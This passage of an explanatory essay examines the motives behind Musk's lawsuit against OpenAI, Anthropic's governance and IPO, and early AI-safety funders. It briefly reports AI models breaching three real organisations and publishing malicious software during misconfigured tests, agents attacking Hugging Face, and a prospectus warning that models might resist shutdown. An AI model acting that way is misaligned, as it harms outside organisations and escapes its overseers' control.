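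The evidence about control also counted against Musk. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, told Fortune that Musk wanted the organisation "like a private fiefdom". Khosla admitted that he had not been present for the internal arguments, and his firm stood to lose a great deal if Musk won. Musk's 2017 emails are stronger evidence. OpenAI says that during a discussion about succession, Musk also surprised the others by speaking of his children controlling AGI, but this is the recollection of his opponent in the lawsuit.

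The lawsuit was also evidence about Musk's motives. He sought more than $130 billion, all of it for OpenAI's nonprofit, so simple greed is an unlikely motive. But he also asked the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman, which would have badly damaged xAI's best-known competitor. He could have made these demands to rescue a charity or to cripple a rival.

Musk founded xAI, a company whose stated purpose was to understand the universe. He could consistently run a business and object to a charity being converted into one. His willingness in 2017 to turn the same charity into a company under his own control is harder to reconcile with that objection. Fortune reports that OpenAI's lawyer, cross-examining Musk, reminded him of his earlier testimony that a for-profit arm was acceptable if investors' profits were capped. Musk replied that it depended on how high the cap was.

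The timing of the lawsuit also counts against Musk. Altman sent him the terms of the for-profit company in August 2018, more than six months before announcing it, and Musk did not reply. In September 2020 Musk complained publicly that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI, but he did not sue until 2024, when he had a rival company. He said that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he did not understand how much until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. A donor might well react that way to a slow change, but Musk testified that he had suspected since 2017 that the others were swindling him, and for most of the time before he sued, he had no AI company that could gain from a lawsuit.

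### Altman's candour and his removal in 2023

Molo opened his cross-examination of Altman by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Molo then asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, and Altman said he had heard people say so.

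Those people included some of OpenAI's directors. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days with a largely new board. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, had already said publicly that he regretted it. In a deposition for Musk's case two years later, Sutskever said he had written other directors a long memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, although he had taken much of the material from one colleague, Mira Murati. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that the board had not acted out of concern about safety or finances.

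The directors' complaint that Altman wasn't candid is a reason to give less weight to what he says about his own motives. It doesn't show what those motives are, because people who aren't candid may be hiding ambition, embarrassment or a plan they expect others to dislike. The employees' motives are just as uncertain. They may have trusted Altman, feared the collapse of their work, or wanted to protect shares they would soon be able to sell. Whatever their reasons, the nonprofit was unable to keep its chief executive out for even a week, although it had the legal power to dismiss him.

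### What discovery adds, and who chooses it

OpenAI's public statements had not revealed what Brockman wrote in his journal. Discovery also produced evidence about conduct. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said its new company would put the mission ahead of returns for investors. According to the ruling on FindLaw, the cap on profits was above $250 billion, and the nonprofit would receive its share of the remaining returns only after the company reached that cap. The nonprofit also transferred all its employees and "substantially all" its intellectual property to the company. Readers of the announcement could not have worked out how little would remain in the charity.

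However, opposing lawyers had chosen nearly everything the public saw. Musk's side looked for evidence of guilt while OpenAI's looked for context, and neither had any reason to publish routine passages in which Brockman might have worried about making AI safe. OpenAI also blacked out large parts of its own motion. Court rules let each side demand only material relevant to the dispute, though parties can try to demand more than that, as OpenAI's critics said it did when it sent subpoenas to campaign groups.

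Discovery also reveals the most about people who write things down. Brockman, Altman and Musk were all arguing about money and control in 2017, but no comparable journal by Altman or Musk has become public. Brockman may therefore look more calculating than the other two only because he wrote down what he was thinking. Founders who follow the case will probably keep fewer diaries, so the next lawsuit may produce less evidence of this kind.

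### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge had the final decision. She accepted its finding and said there was a "substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that the cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022.

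Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the verdict form told jurors to decide first whether each claim was filed too late and, if it was, to go no further on it. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust or unjustly enriched anybody. Musk wrote afterwards that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, but the jury had not found that they stole one. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the lawsuit an after-the-fact contrivance and an attempt to sabotage a competitor, which the jury had not found either.

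The finding does weaken one part of Musk's story. To reject his claims as filed too late, jurors had to conclude that he knew, or should have known, about OpenAI's change well before 2023, but they did not have to decide whether his anger was genuine.

Musk promised to appeal, and several headlines suggested that he already had. The next day he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, because a party normally can't appeal until the court has dealt with the whole case. By mid-August she had not ruled and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq. Blumberg reports in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* that xAI did begin an appeal in July, but in another lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

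The original case also continues, with Musk and xAI pursuing competition claims, including that OpenAI restricted its investors from funding rivals. OpenAI has counterclaims for unfair competition and interference with its business, and in July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle everything. Musk has an obvious commercial interest in the remaining claims, but no court needs to decide whether he is also sincere about the charity.

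### OpenAI after the restructuring

The verdict left OpenAI's new structure in place. Since October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The foundation appoints the company's directors and received about 26 percent of its shares, then worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors received the rest. Their shares are ordinary ones, so their profits are no longer capped.

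OpenAI says its foundation is on course to become the best-resourced nonprofit in history. Brunson points out in OpenAI's defence that the charity still exists and shares in the company's success. But a foundation whose wealth consists mostly of OpenAI shares loses money when the company holds back a profitable product. Its directors, who are supposed to restrain the company for the sake of the mission, now have a charitable reason as well as a commercial one to let it grow.

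In February 2022, Altman shared a plan with Microsoft that included removing the nonprofit from "formal control". In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can enforce the duties of charities, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control. The attorneys general could insist on that without establishing Altman's motives.

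## Anthropic: a company that warns about what it sells

Dario Amodei led OpenAI's research until he resigned at the end of 2020. Early in 2021 he founded Anthropic in San Francisco with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues. Early investors included Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. Anthropic sells Claude, a family of AI models, and its founders warn that more capable models could escape human control. The company went public on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion and that the company was worth about $2 trillion once trading began.

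### Why the founders left OpenAI

In 2023 Amodei told Fortune that a group inside OpenAI had believed more strongly than their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that making them bigger would not be enough to make them safe. In a 2024 podcast with Lex Fridman he rejected two popular explanations for the group's departure, that they objected to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft and that they disliked selling the technology. He said he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He also said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. The next year he told another interviewer that the leaders of an AI company have to be honest and sincerely motivated, because otherwise the people working for them are contributing to something bad.

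Two journalists who interviewed many of OpenAI's staff describe a more personal quarrel. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) says the Amodeis complained to people around them about manipulation by Sam Altman. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025) says they also clashed with Greg Brockman over whether he could join the language-model work. Hao reports that Amodei and other safety-minded staff were alarmed to learn what Altman had promised Microsoft, because the terms might make it hard to stop the release of an unsafe model.

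This seems to contradict what Amodei told Fridman about Microsoft. Both accounts could be true if he accepted the need for Microsoft's money but felt that Altman had misled him about the terms, which would also explain his later remarks about honest leaders. "A different vision" is a polite way to describe distrust of a former boss. None of these accounts rules out the possibility that Amodei also wanted to be in charge, as people who leave to start a rival company often do.

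On the day of the listing, Amodei gave a warmer explanation. He wrote that the founders believed the technology "should be built for the benefit of humankind", and recalled that his father had died of a disease that later became curable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He listed the dangers in the same message. He trained in biology, so he may well have had medical progress in mind all along, but he was looking back almost six years and writing to new shareholders.

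### The case for building it

Anthropic's founders accepted an argument also made at OpenAI's founding, that someone careful should build advanced AI because someone would build it anyway. They added two claims, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* states briefly. The first is that effective safety research requires studying the most capable models, which only a company with large revenues can afford to train. The second is that Anthropic can start a "race to the top", but only if it is a serious competitor. In such a race, other companies would copy its precautions because customers, recruits and governments had come to expect them.

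Some failures do appear only in very capable models. For example, nobody could study how a model behaves when it realises it is being tested until models could realise this. But much safety research needs only access to such a model, which Anthropic could in principle have got from another company. Other useful work can be done with smaller models.

Competitors have also copied Anthropic at times. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before training or releasing models above certain levels of danger. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year. But competitors can follow a bad example just as easily, so a company that hopes to lead by example also does more harm when it lowers its standards.

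The main weakness of both claims is that neither sets a stopping point. If safety research needs the best models, it will always need the next ones, and if influence depends on commercial success, more success is always better. In October 2026 Anthropic published its share prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to potential investors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as a plan to have AI develop better AI, with a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. This is close to what I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic concedes in the prospectus that flaws could pass from one model to the next and be hard to detect.

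### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Willison (2026) found that its 2021 charter committed the company to developing advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that every later version he saw uses "the long term benefit of humanity" instead. Neither wording mentions catastrophe. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company affects. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue the directors for failing to balance these interests properly, and in a listed company they need to hold about $2 million of shares. Someone harmed by Claude who owns no shares could not sue the directors for breaching this duty.

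The founders thought the legal form was too weak by itself, because it permits directors to consider the public but gives them little reason to. They therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust holds a special share, Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees have since elected their own successors for one-year terms. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy.

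The first trustees included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, who left in 2024 to work for the US government. Recent appointees are known for work outside AI safety. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's supreme court, had joined. Ben Bernanke, who ran the US central bank during the 2008 financial crisis, has also joined. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it described the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". To thezvi, the Trust looks like a good body for general governance but not for AI safety.

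A company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders holds a special share, called Class F, that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder business, however many shares Anthropic sells to the public. Any four of the seven decide how to use those votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't reach a majority, the votes generally follow those of the public shareholders. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has no say in how the votes are used. The arrangement ends after a transition if the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

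The Trust elects four of the board's seven directors, but it can fill only three of those seats alone. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust nominates the seventh director, whose vote could break a tie, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The founders are expected to control this committee, and Daniela Amodei sits on it, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Since the founders' votes also decide the other three seats, the Trust would need their agreement to get a majority against them.

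The Trust has also been slow to use its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) showed in early October that one of the four board seats the Trust fills had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders, with Dario Amodei entitled to break a tie.

The rules for changing the Trust favour the shareholders too. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to amend it in 2023. The trustees could agree changes with the shareholders or, until the Trust could elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change it without the trustees' consent, and the majority required would grow over time. Anthropic defended this shareholder power as a failsafe for an experiment that might go wrong. The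 trust agreement was still unpublished on 7 October 2026, so outsiders could not check the details.

In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together have been able to overrule the Trust since the listing. Employees vote on this through another special class of shares, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Generous employees may care more than most about the mission, but Anthropic has given its employees a formal role in doing something similar to what OpenAI's employees did when they helped to undo their board's dismissal of Altman.

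So the structure protects Anthropic well against outside investors but badly against its founders. If the founders are as worried as they say and stay that way, this is an advantage, because shareholders can't force them to release a model they consider unsafe. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that shareholders must have faith that seven people will always do the right thing. Everyone else must have the same faith. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Brockman wanted a structure that would be safe whatever Elon Musk's motives turned out to be, but Anthropic's depends heavily on its founders' motives.

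### The giving pledges

The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and the company has pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each of the seven founders, including some options. At the offer price of $83, each holding was worth about $20 billion, so a founder who kept the promise would give away about $16 billion and have about $4 billion left.

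If the founders keep their pledges, money is less likely to be their main motive, but they could still be seeking status or control. Deciding where to give $16 billion is a kind of power, and being known for giving it away earns admiration. The pledges also leave a financial incentive in place, because a founder who means to fund good causes with Anthropic shares has, like the OpenAI Foundation, a charitable reason to want a high share price. Outsiders will have to wait to see whether the founders keep their pledges, because the founders mostly can't sell their shares for up to a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

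### Rival readings of the warnings

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, the co-founder who runs Anthropic's policy work, published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He compared people thinking about AI to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark thought people who turn on the light today find "a real and mysterious creature". He said he was optimistic about how far the technology would go and deeply afraid of it.

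David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied the next day. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to control an industry come to serve some of its companies. On this theory, Anthropic frightens politicians into passing laws that a rich company can easily obey but a small one can't. Yann LeCun made a similar accusation a month later, when Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a largely automated spying campaign. He thought Anthropic's real aim was to regulate freely downloadable models out of existence.

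Clark called the attack perplexing. A week after the attack, Amodei published a longer reply. He wrote that Anthropic wanted a single national standard and had supported California's law only because Congress had not passed one. He pointed out that the law exempted smaller companies, and that Anthropic sold Claude to tens of thousands of start-ups and would gain nothing by harming them.

Sacks had interests too. He came from an industry that invests in start-ups, and his government wanted to stop states from regulating AI. These interests don't show that he was wrong, any more than Anthropic's interest in its reputation shows that Clark was wrong.

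Other sceptics think the warnings are marketing. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful, and business customers may prefer to buy such a product from the company that seems most careful.

Other critics accept that the founders are worried but think they should be much more worried. Yoshua Bengio's letter urging researchers to leave the leading AI companies applies to Anthropic as much as to its competitors. Moran mentions a lawsuit by a coalition of advocacy groups accusing Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. David Hsu of the Wharton business school complained to CBS News that Anthropic wanted investors' money for a race towards greater autonomy, even though it admitted that safety might not keep up.

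More than one of these readings can be true, but each leads us to expect different behaviour. If the concern is sincere, Anthropic should sometimes give up money or advantage to reduce a danger. If the warnings are only marketing, it should warn prominently but never give up a sale because of the danger. If it wants regulatory capture, it should back rules that cost its competitors more than they cost Anthropic. And if the critics who think it worries too little are right, we should expect it to set aside its precautions whenever they threaten its place among the leaders.

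### Claude's delay and the fight over rules

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but kept it for safety research instead of selling it. Amodei has said that he feared starting a race. He gave up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot, which we would expect if his concern was sincere, but not if the marketing or capture theory was right. Nobody at Anthropic could have known how popular chatbots would be, however, so the sacrifice probably looked smaller at the time. The delay didn't prevent the race, and Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023.

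Anthropic's record on regulation doesn't fit Sacks's theory well. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state act against a developer before a disaster happened. Anthropic asked legislators to weaken it, mainly by allowing enforcement only after harm had occurred. Once they had amended the bill, Anthropic said only that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53, days before it passed. SB 53 requires all developers of the largest models to report serious incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety plans as well.

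A company trying to crush start-ups would have wanted strict rules without exemptions. Anthropic instead asked for SB 1047 to be weakened in 2024, and its late endorsement of SB 53 in 2025 makes it unlikely that it was mainly responsible for that law. A weaker version of the capture theory fits better. Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, so the law required little new spending from it and could force less careful rivals of its own size to spend more. But a sincerely worried company would also support SB 53, because it would want competitors to adopt its precautions. Its requests to weaken SB 1047 are harder to explain by sincere concern, though Anthropic may have honestly thought the first draft would work badly. Critics who think Anthropic is not worried enough would have expected those requests.

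In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation, as both the sincere reading and the capture reading would predict. That month it also fell out with the Pentagon because it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. A company trying to capture its regulators would be unlikely to choose such a fight. The refusal fits the sincere reading best, although it also impressed some customers and potential recruits, as the marketing reading would suggest.

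### The pledge to pause

Anthropic wrote in its 2023 scaling policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, in the newsletter itbb, recalls that this promise came with a comparison to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. One critic told the newsletter's readers that Anthropic employees had assured him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to pause.

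On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. It offered published safety plans and regular risk reports instead. Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who had been in charge of the policy, told TIME that it made no sense to stop alone while competitors were racing ahead.

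His reason is consistent with the founders' original argument. If the world is safer with Anthropic among the leaders, a pause that puts less careful companies ahead could make things worse. A sincerely worried founder could therefore have dropped the pledge, but his worry would not have been a reason to expect it, and the employees who talked about the mast clearly expected the company to keep it. Anthropic was also already making this argument for competing in 2023, and it made the pledge anyway.

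The critics who think Anthropic is not worried enough predicted this change best. According to itb, the company was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise, so a pause would have cost it far less then than in 2026. The marketing reading also fits the change fairly well, because the promise earned Anthropic goodwill for more than two years without forcing it to pause. But a company that cared only about its image might have kept the wording and quietly interpreted it loosely, which would have attracted less criticism. The capture theory doesn't bear on the change.

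### Growth and what it costs to stop

Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Growth by itself doesn't show which reading of the founders' motives is right, because both greedy founders and founders who need money to study the best models would want it.

Spending commitments matter more because they affect the cost of a pause. The Tech Portal puts them at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, with about $70 billion due within a year. They include up to $120.5 billion for computing from Musk's company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes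 the change to the cost of renting extra computing at short notice.

Anthropic could still afford to delay a new model for a while. It had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale, and could keep selling its existing models. A delay of several years would be harder to afford, because it has promised to pay for far more computing than its present revenue can support. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted by Head Topics, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly, and Anthropic's computing contracts raise that cost every year.

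### The incidents of summer 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests were misconfigured, and the earliest breach happened in April. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters.

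If Anthropic's warnings were marketing, we would not expect these announcements. A model that hacks may sound powerful, but Anthropic was selling carefulness, and it had to admit that it had set up its own tests badly. Sincere concern would explain the disclosure, but so would ordinary prudence, since the victims might have found out anyway and OpenAI was already in trouble over its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The incidents also show that people who worry about AI can be careless enough to connect a test to the wrong systems.

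Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside partners and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. Sincere concern would explain this too, but OpenAI also paused part of its training that summer. Because two companies with different reputations responded similarly to similar accidents, we can learn little from their responses about how their motives differ. The critics who want more worry could add that both pauses were short and partial, and that Anthropic's revenue for the quarter still rose by 47 percent.

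### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. Its title echoes "Pacing the Frontier", a staff letter from July. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", if researchers used the time to learn how to control them. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to bringing in the evaluators. ANI reported that Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

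We would expect an essay like this if the concern were sincere, or if Anthropic hoped for a race to the top, a hope that Altman's promise partly fulfilled. We would also expect it on the capture reading, because an agreed slowdown would protect today's leaders from newcomers and would suit a leader that was falling behind. Anthropic was struggling against OpenAI that quarter, by thezvi's account, and OpenAI had begun releasing its strongest model nine days before the essay. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which thezvi considered clearly the best model available in late October.

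Amodei had not offered to slow down alone, so that release is less hypocritical than it looks. In thezvi's reading, the prospectus repeats the condition: Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators by itself, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anyone who thinks a slowdown by one company would only help its competitors will find this reasonable. Critics who think the danger is as great as Amodei describes will answer that somebody has to go first, and that a company with a leading model and more than $100 billion in the bank is well placed to do so.

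The prospectus also provides some evidence against the theory that Anthropic's warnings are marketing. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist being shut down. CBS News treats these warnings as extraordinary for a company, while thezvi complains that they are mild compared with what Anthropic has said elsewhere. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, so the warnings are weak evidence of sincerity. But if talk of extinction helped to sell Anthropic, we would expect the company to emphasise it in its biggest sale, that of its own shares, whereas thezvi found that the prospectus played the danger down.

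On the day of the listing in November, Amodei made a promise that sounded stronger than the essay. He wrote that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems were safe and under human control, and would not give in to business or political pressure. Anthropic had a leading model again by then, so he was not asking for caution only when it was behind. But he didn't say what would count as confidence, or who besides Anthropic would judge it. The policy Anthropic had dropped in February was more specific on both points.

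## The funders: Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna, and Bankman-Fried

Unlike Anthropic, which can pay for safety research out of its sales, the institutes that first studied the dangers of AI had almost nothing to sell and depended on donations, mostly from a few people who had made fortunes in technology. These donors rarely did research themselves, so their motives could affect it only through which work they funded, whom they chose to do it and what they asked for in return.

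### Peter Thiel

Peter Thiel, who co-founded the payment company PayPal, began supporting the Singularity Institute in 2006 by offering to match up to $100,000 of other people's gifts. His foundation's donations eventually totalled $1,627,000, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*. In September 2006 he also promised $3.5 million for research on postponing ageing, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research* (2006). Both gifts fit his desire for technology to transform human life and his willingness to back people whom respectable institutions ignored, but they don't suggest that he was mainly afraid of AI.

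Thiel's support also led to an investment. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced him to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and that Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Thiel can't have planned the investment in 2006, four years before DeepMind existed, but donors to a small field often meet its most ambitious people before other investors do.

Thiel later turned against the people he had funded. He thinks that technology has stagnated and that a world government would hold it back further, a threat he calls "apocalyptic" (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, 2025, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch). In private lectures in autumn 2025, he said that a modern Antichrist would be someone who wanted to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky as an example. MIRI's leaders now want governments to agree on the kind of control that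 Thiel fears.

Thiel was once MIRI's most important donor, yet its staff arrived at a position he detests. This counts against the simplest theory of donor influence, that researchers conclude whatever their donor wants. But MIRI had found other donors by then. If Thiel had remained its only large source of money, its staff might have reached the same conclusion and MIRI might then have had to close.

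### Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk

One of those other donors was Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. MIRI credits him with donating $1,085,447. He also co-founded the Cambridge centre for existential risk and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on dangers from advanced technology. He now gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In late 2025 the fund offered to match up to $1.6 million of donations to MIRI's first fundraiser since 2019. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, the fundraiser secured the full match and raised $3.4 million in all, about 56 percent of its target.

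Tallinn has also invested in the companies that worry him. He put money into DeepMind and in 2021 led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. He has said such investments let him stay close to developers and argue for caution from the inside, but has admitted that backing a careful company also adds another competitor. With Anthropic worth about $2 trillion, he may have made far more from AI than he has given away to restrain it. However, he signed FLI's open letter of March 2023 asking every laboratory to stop training its most powerful models for six months, which he would have had no reason to do if he cared mainly about his shares.

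Musk gave FLI $10 million in January 2015 to fund research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI held an open competition, with outside reviewers choosing the winners, and in July it announced about $7 million for 37 research teams, most of them at universities. MIRI lists about $250,000 from FLI among its donations. Musk was already worried about DeepMind, but he didn't choose the projects, so the grant was a poor way to fight it and his motives had few ways of affecting the results.

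### Moskovitz, Tuna and Open Philanthropy

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist, have given much more. Their foundation, Good Ventures, takes advice on grants from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Under Holden Karnofsky, it became the field's largest funder. Campos and Schiff count $330 million in grants by 2023, though other totals differ depending on which grants people classify as AI safety.

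Open Philanthropy ranks causes by importance, neglect and tractability, meaning how much good extra money could do. Karnofsky had turned down the Singularity Institute, partly because few experts endorsed it. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) traces how he changed his mind. It draws on 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 with people in effective altruism, existential-risk research and transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human limits. It also uses 15 later interviews about AI safety, and compares AI safety with two other causes, tropical diseases and laboratory-grown meat.

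In their account, Open Philanthropy's staff talked informally with researchers and investors who had already warned of catastrophic risks. An open letter from FLI and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* then helped persuade Karnofsky that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought more about the question than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. He may have been right, since almost no universities studied the subject. But a funder who mainly consults people who are already alarmed will tend to hear that the alarm is justified. Later interviews that Taillandier and colleagues quote suggest many effective altruists know how much such decisions depend on judgement.

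Moskovitz had little to gain financially from these grants when they began. That changed in 2021, when he joined Tallinn in Anthropic's first large funding round. He has since reportedly moved the shares into a nonprofit vehicle, which stops him from spending the proceeds on himself. But if the proceeds will fund future grants, he has the same charitable reason as Anthropic's founders to want a high share price.

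### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), which explains a grant of $30 million over three years, is the best record of what a funder in this field wanted. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" this partnership. It reasoned that if AI transformed society within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that only worked on the risks.

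So Open Philanthropy was openly buying influence. Somebody who feared a catastrophe might well want influence over a company that could cause one, but so might somebody who wanted status or control. The write-up mentions both kinds of benefit, as staff hoped to increase safety research, but also to meet top researchers and be better placed to promote their own ideas.

At the end of the document, the staff declared some personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Earlier, the staff say they considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best organisations for such a partnership "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", who included Amodei and Christiano. OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, but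 Open Philanthropy proposed general support, which could also pay for making AI more capable.

Karnofsky may have had no better advisers to ask. Few people both knew about AI and took its dangers seriously, many of them lived around San Francisco, and a rule against funding friends would have excluded much of the field. But declaring a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, and readers still can't tell whether strangers with the same plans would have received $30 million.

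They would now have trouble asking the question about most grants. According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it generally stopped publicly disclosing such ties in August 2017 and took most of the old disclosures off its website, because some of them seemed to invade people's privacy unnecessarily. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that mattered to the case for a grant, so we can't tell from the OpenAI disclosure how common such ties were.

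Critics inside the field complain instead that the grant helped OpenAI speed up the race. The $30 million was more than a fifth of the donations OpenAI received from 2016 to 2020. The usual defence, which Campos and Schiff attribute to Moskovitz, is that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere or looked for investors a little sooner. In the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had read messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". Another replied that the important question was whether, without it, OpenAI would have achieved enough to attract Microsoft's $1 billion before running out of money.

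The defence also implies that the donors had less influence, because the less OpenAI needed the money, the less reason it had to listen to them. Defenders have to believe that the grant was too small to speed OpenAI up much but large enough to make it safer. This could be true, because a director can change some decisions by arguing well, but then the size of the grant does little to explain his influence.

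Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year and was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. Open Philanthropy's connection with the board therefore outlasted its grant. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic.

### How a donor's motive reaches the work

Open Philanthropy could ask for a board seat because it was offering an unusually large sum. Donors more often influence research by choosing the topic. A donor who thinks preventing extinction matters most will fund alignment research before studies of biased hiring software. Every resulting paper may be sound, but a reader who counts papers could conclude that extinction is the greater danger only because more people were paid to study it.

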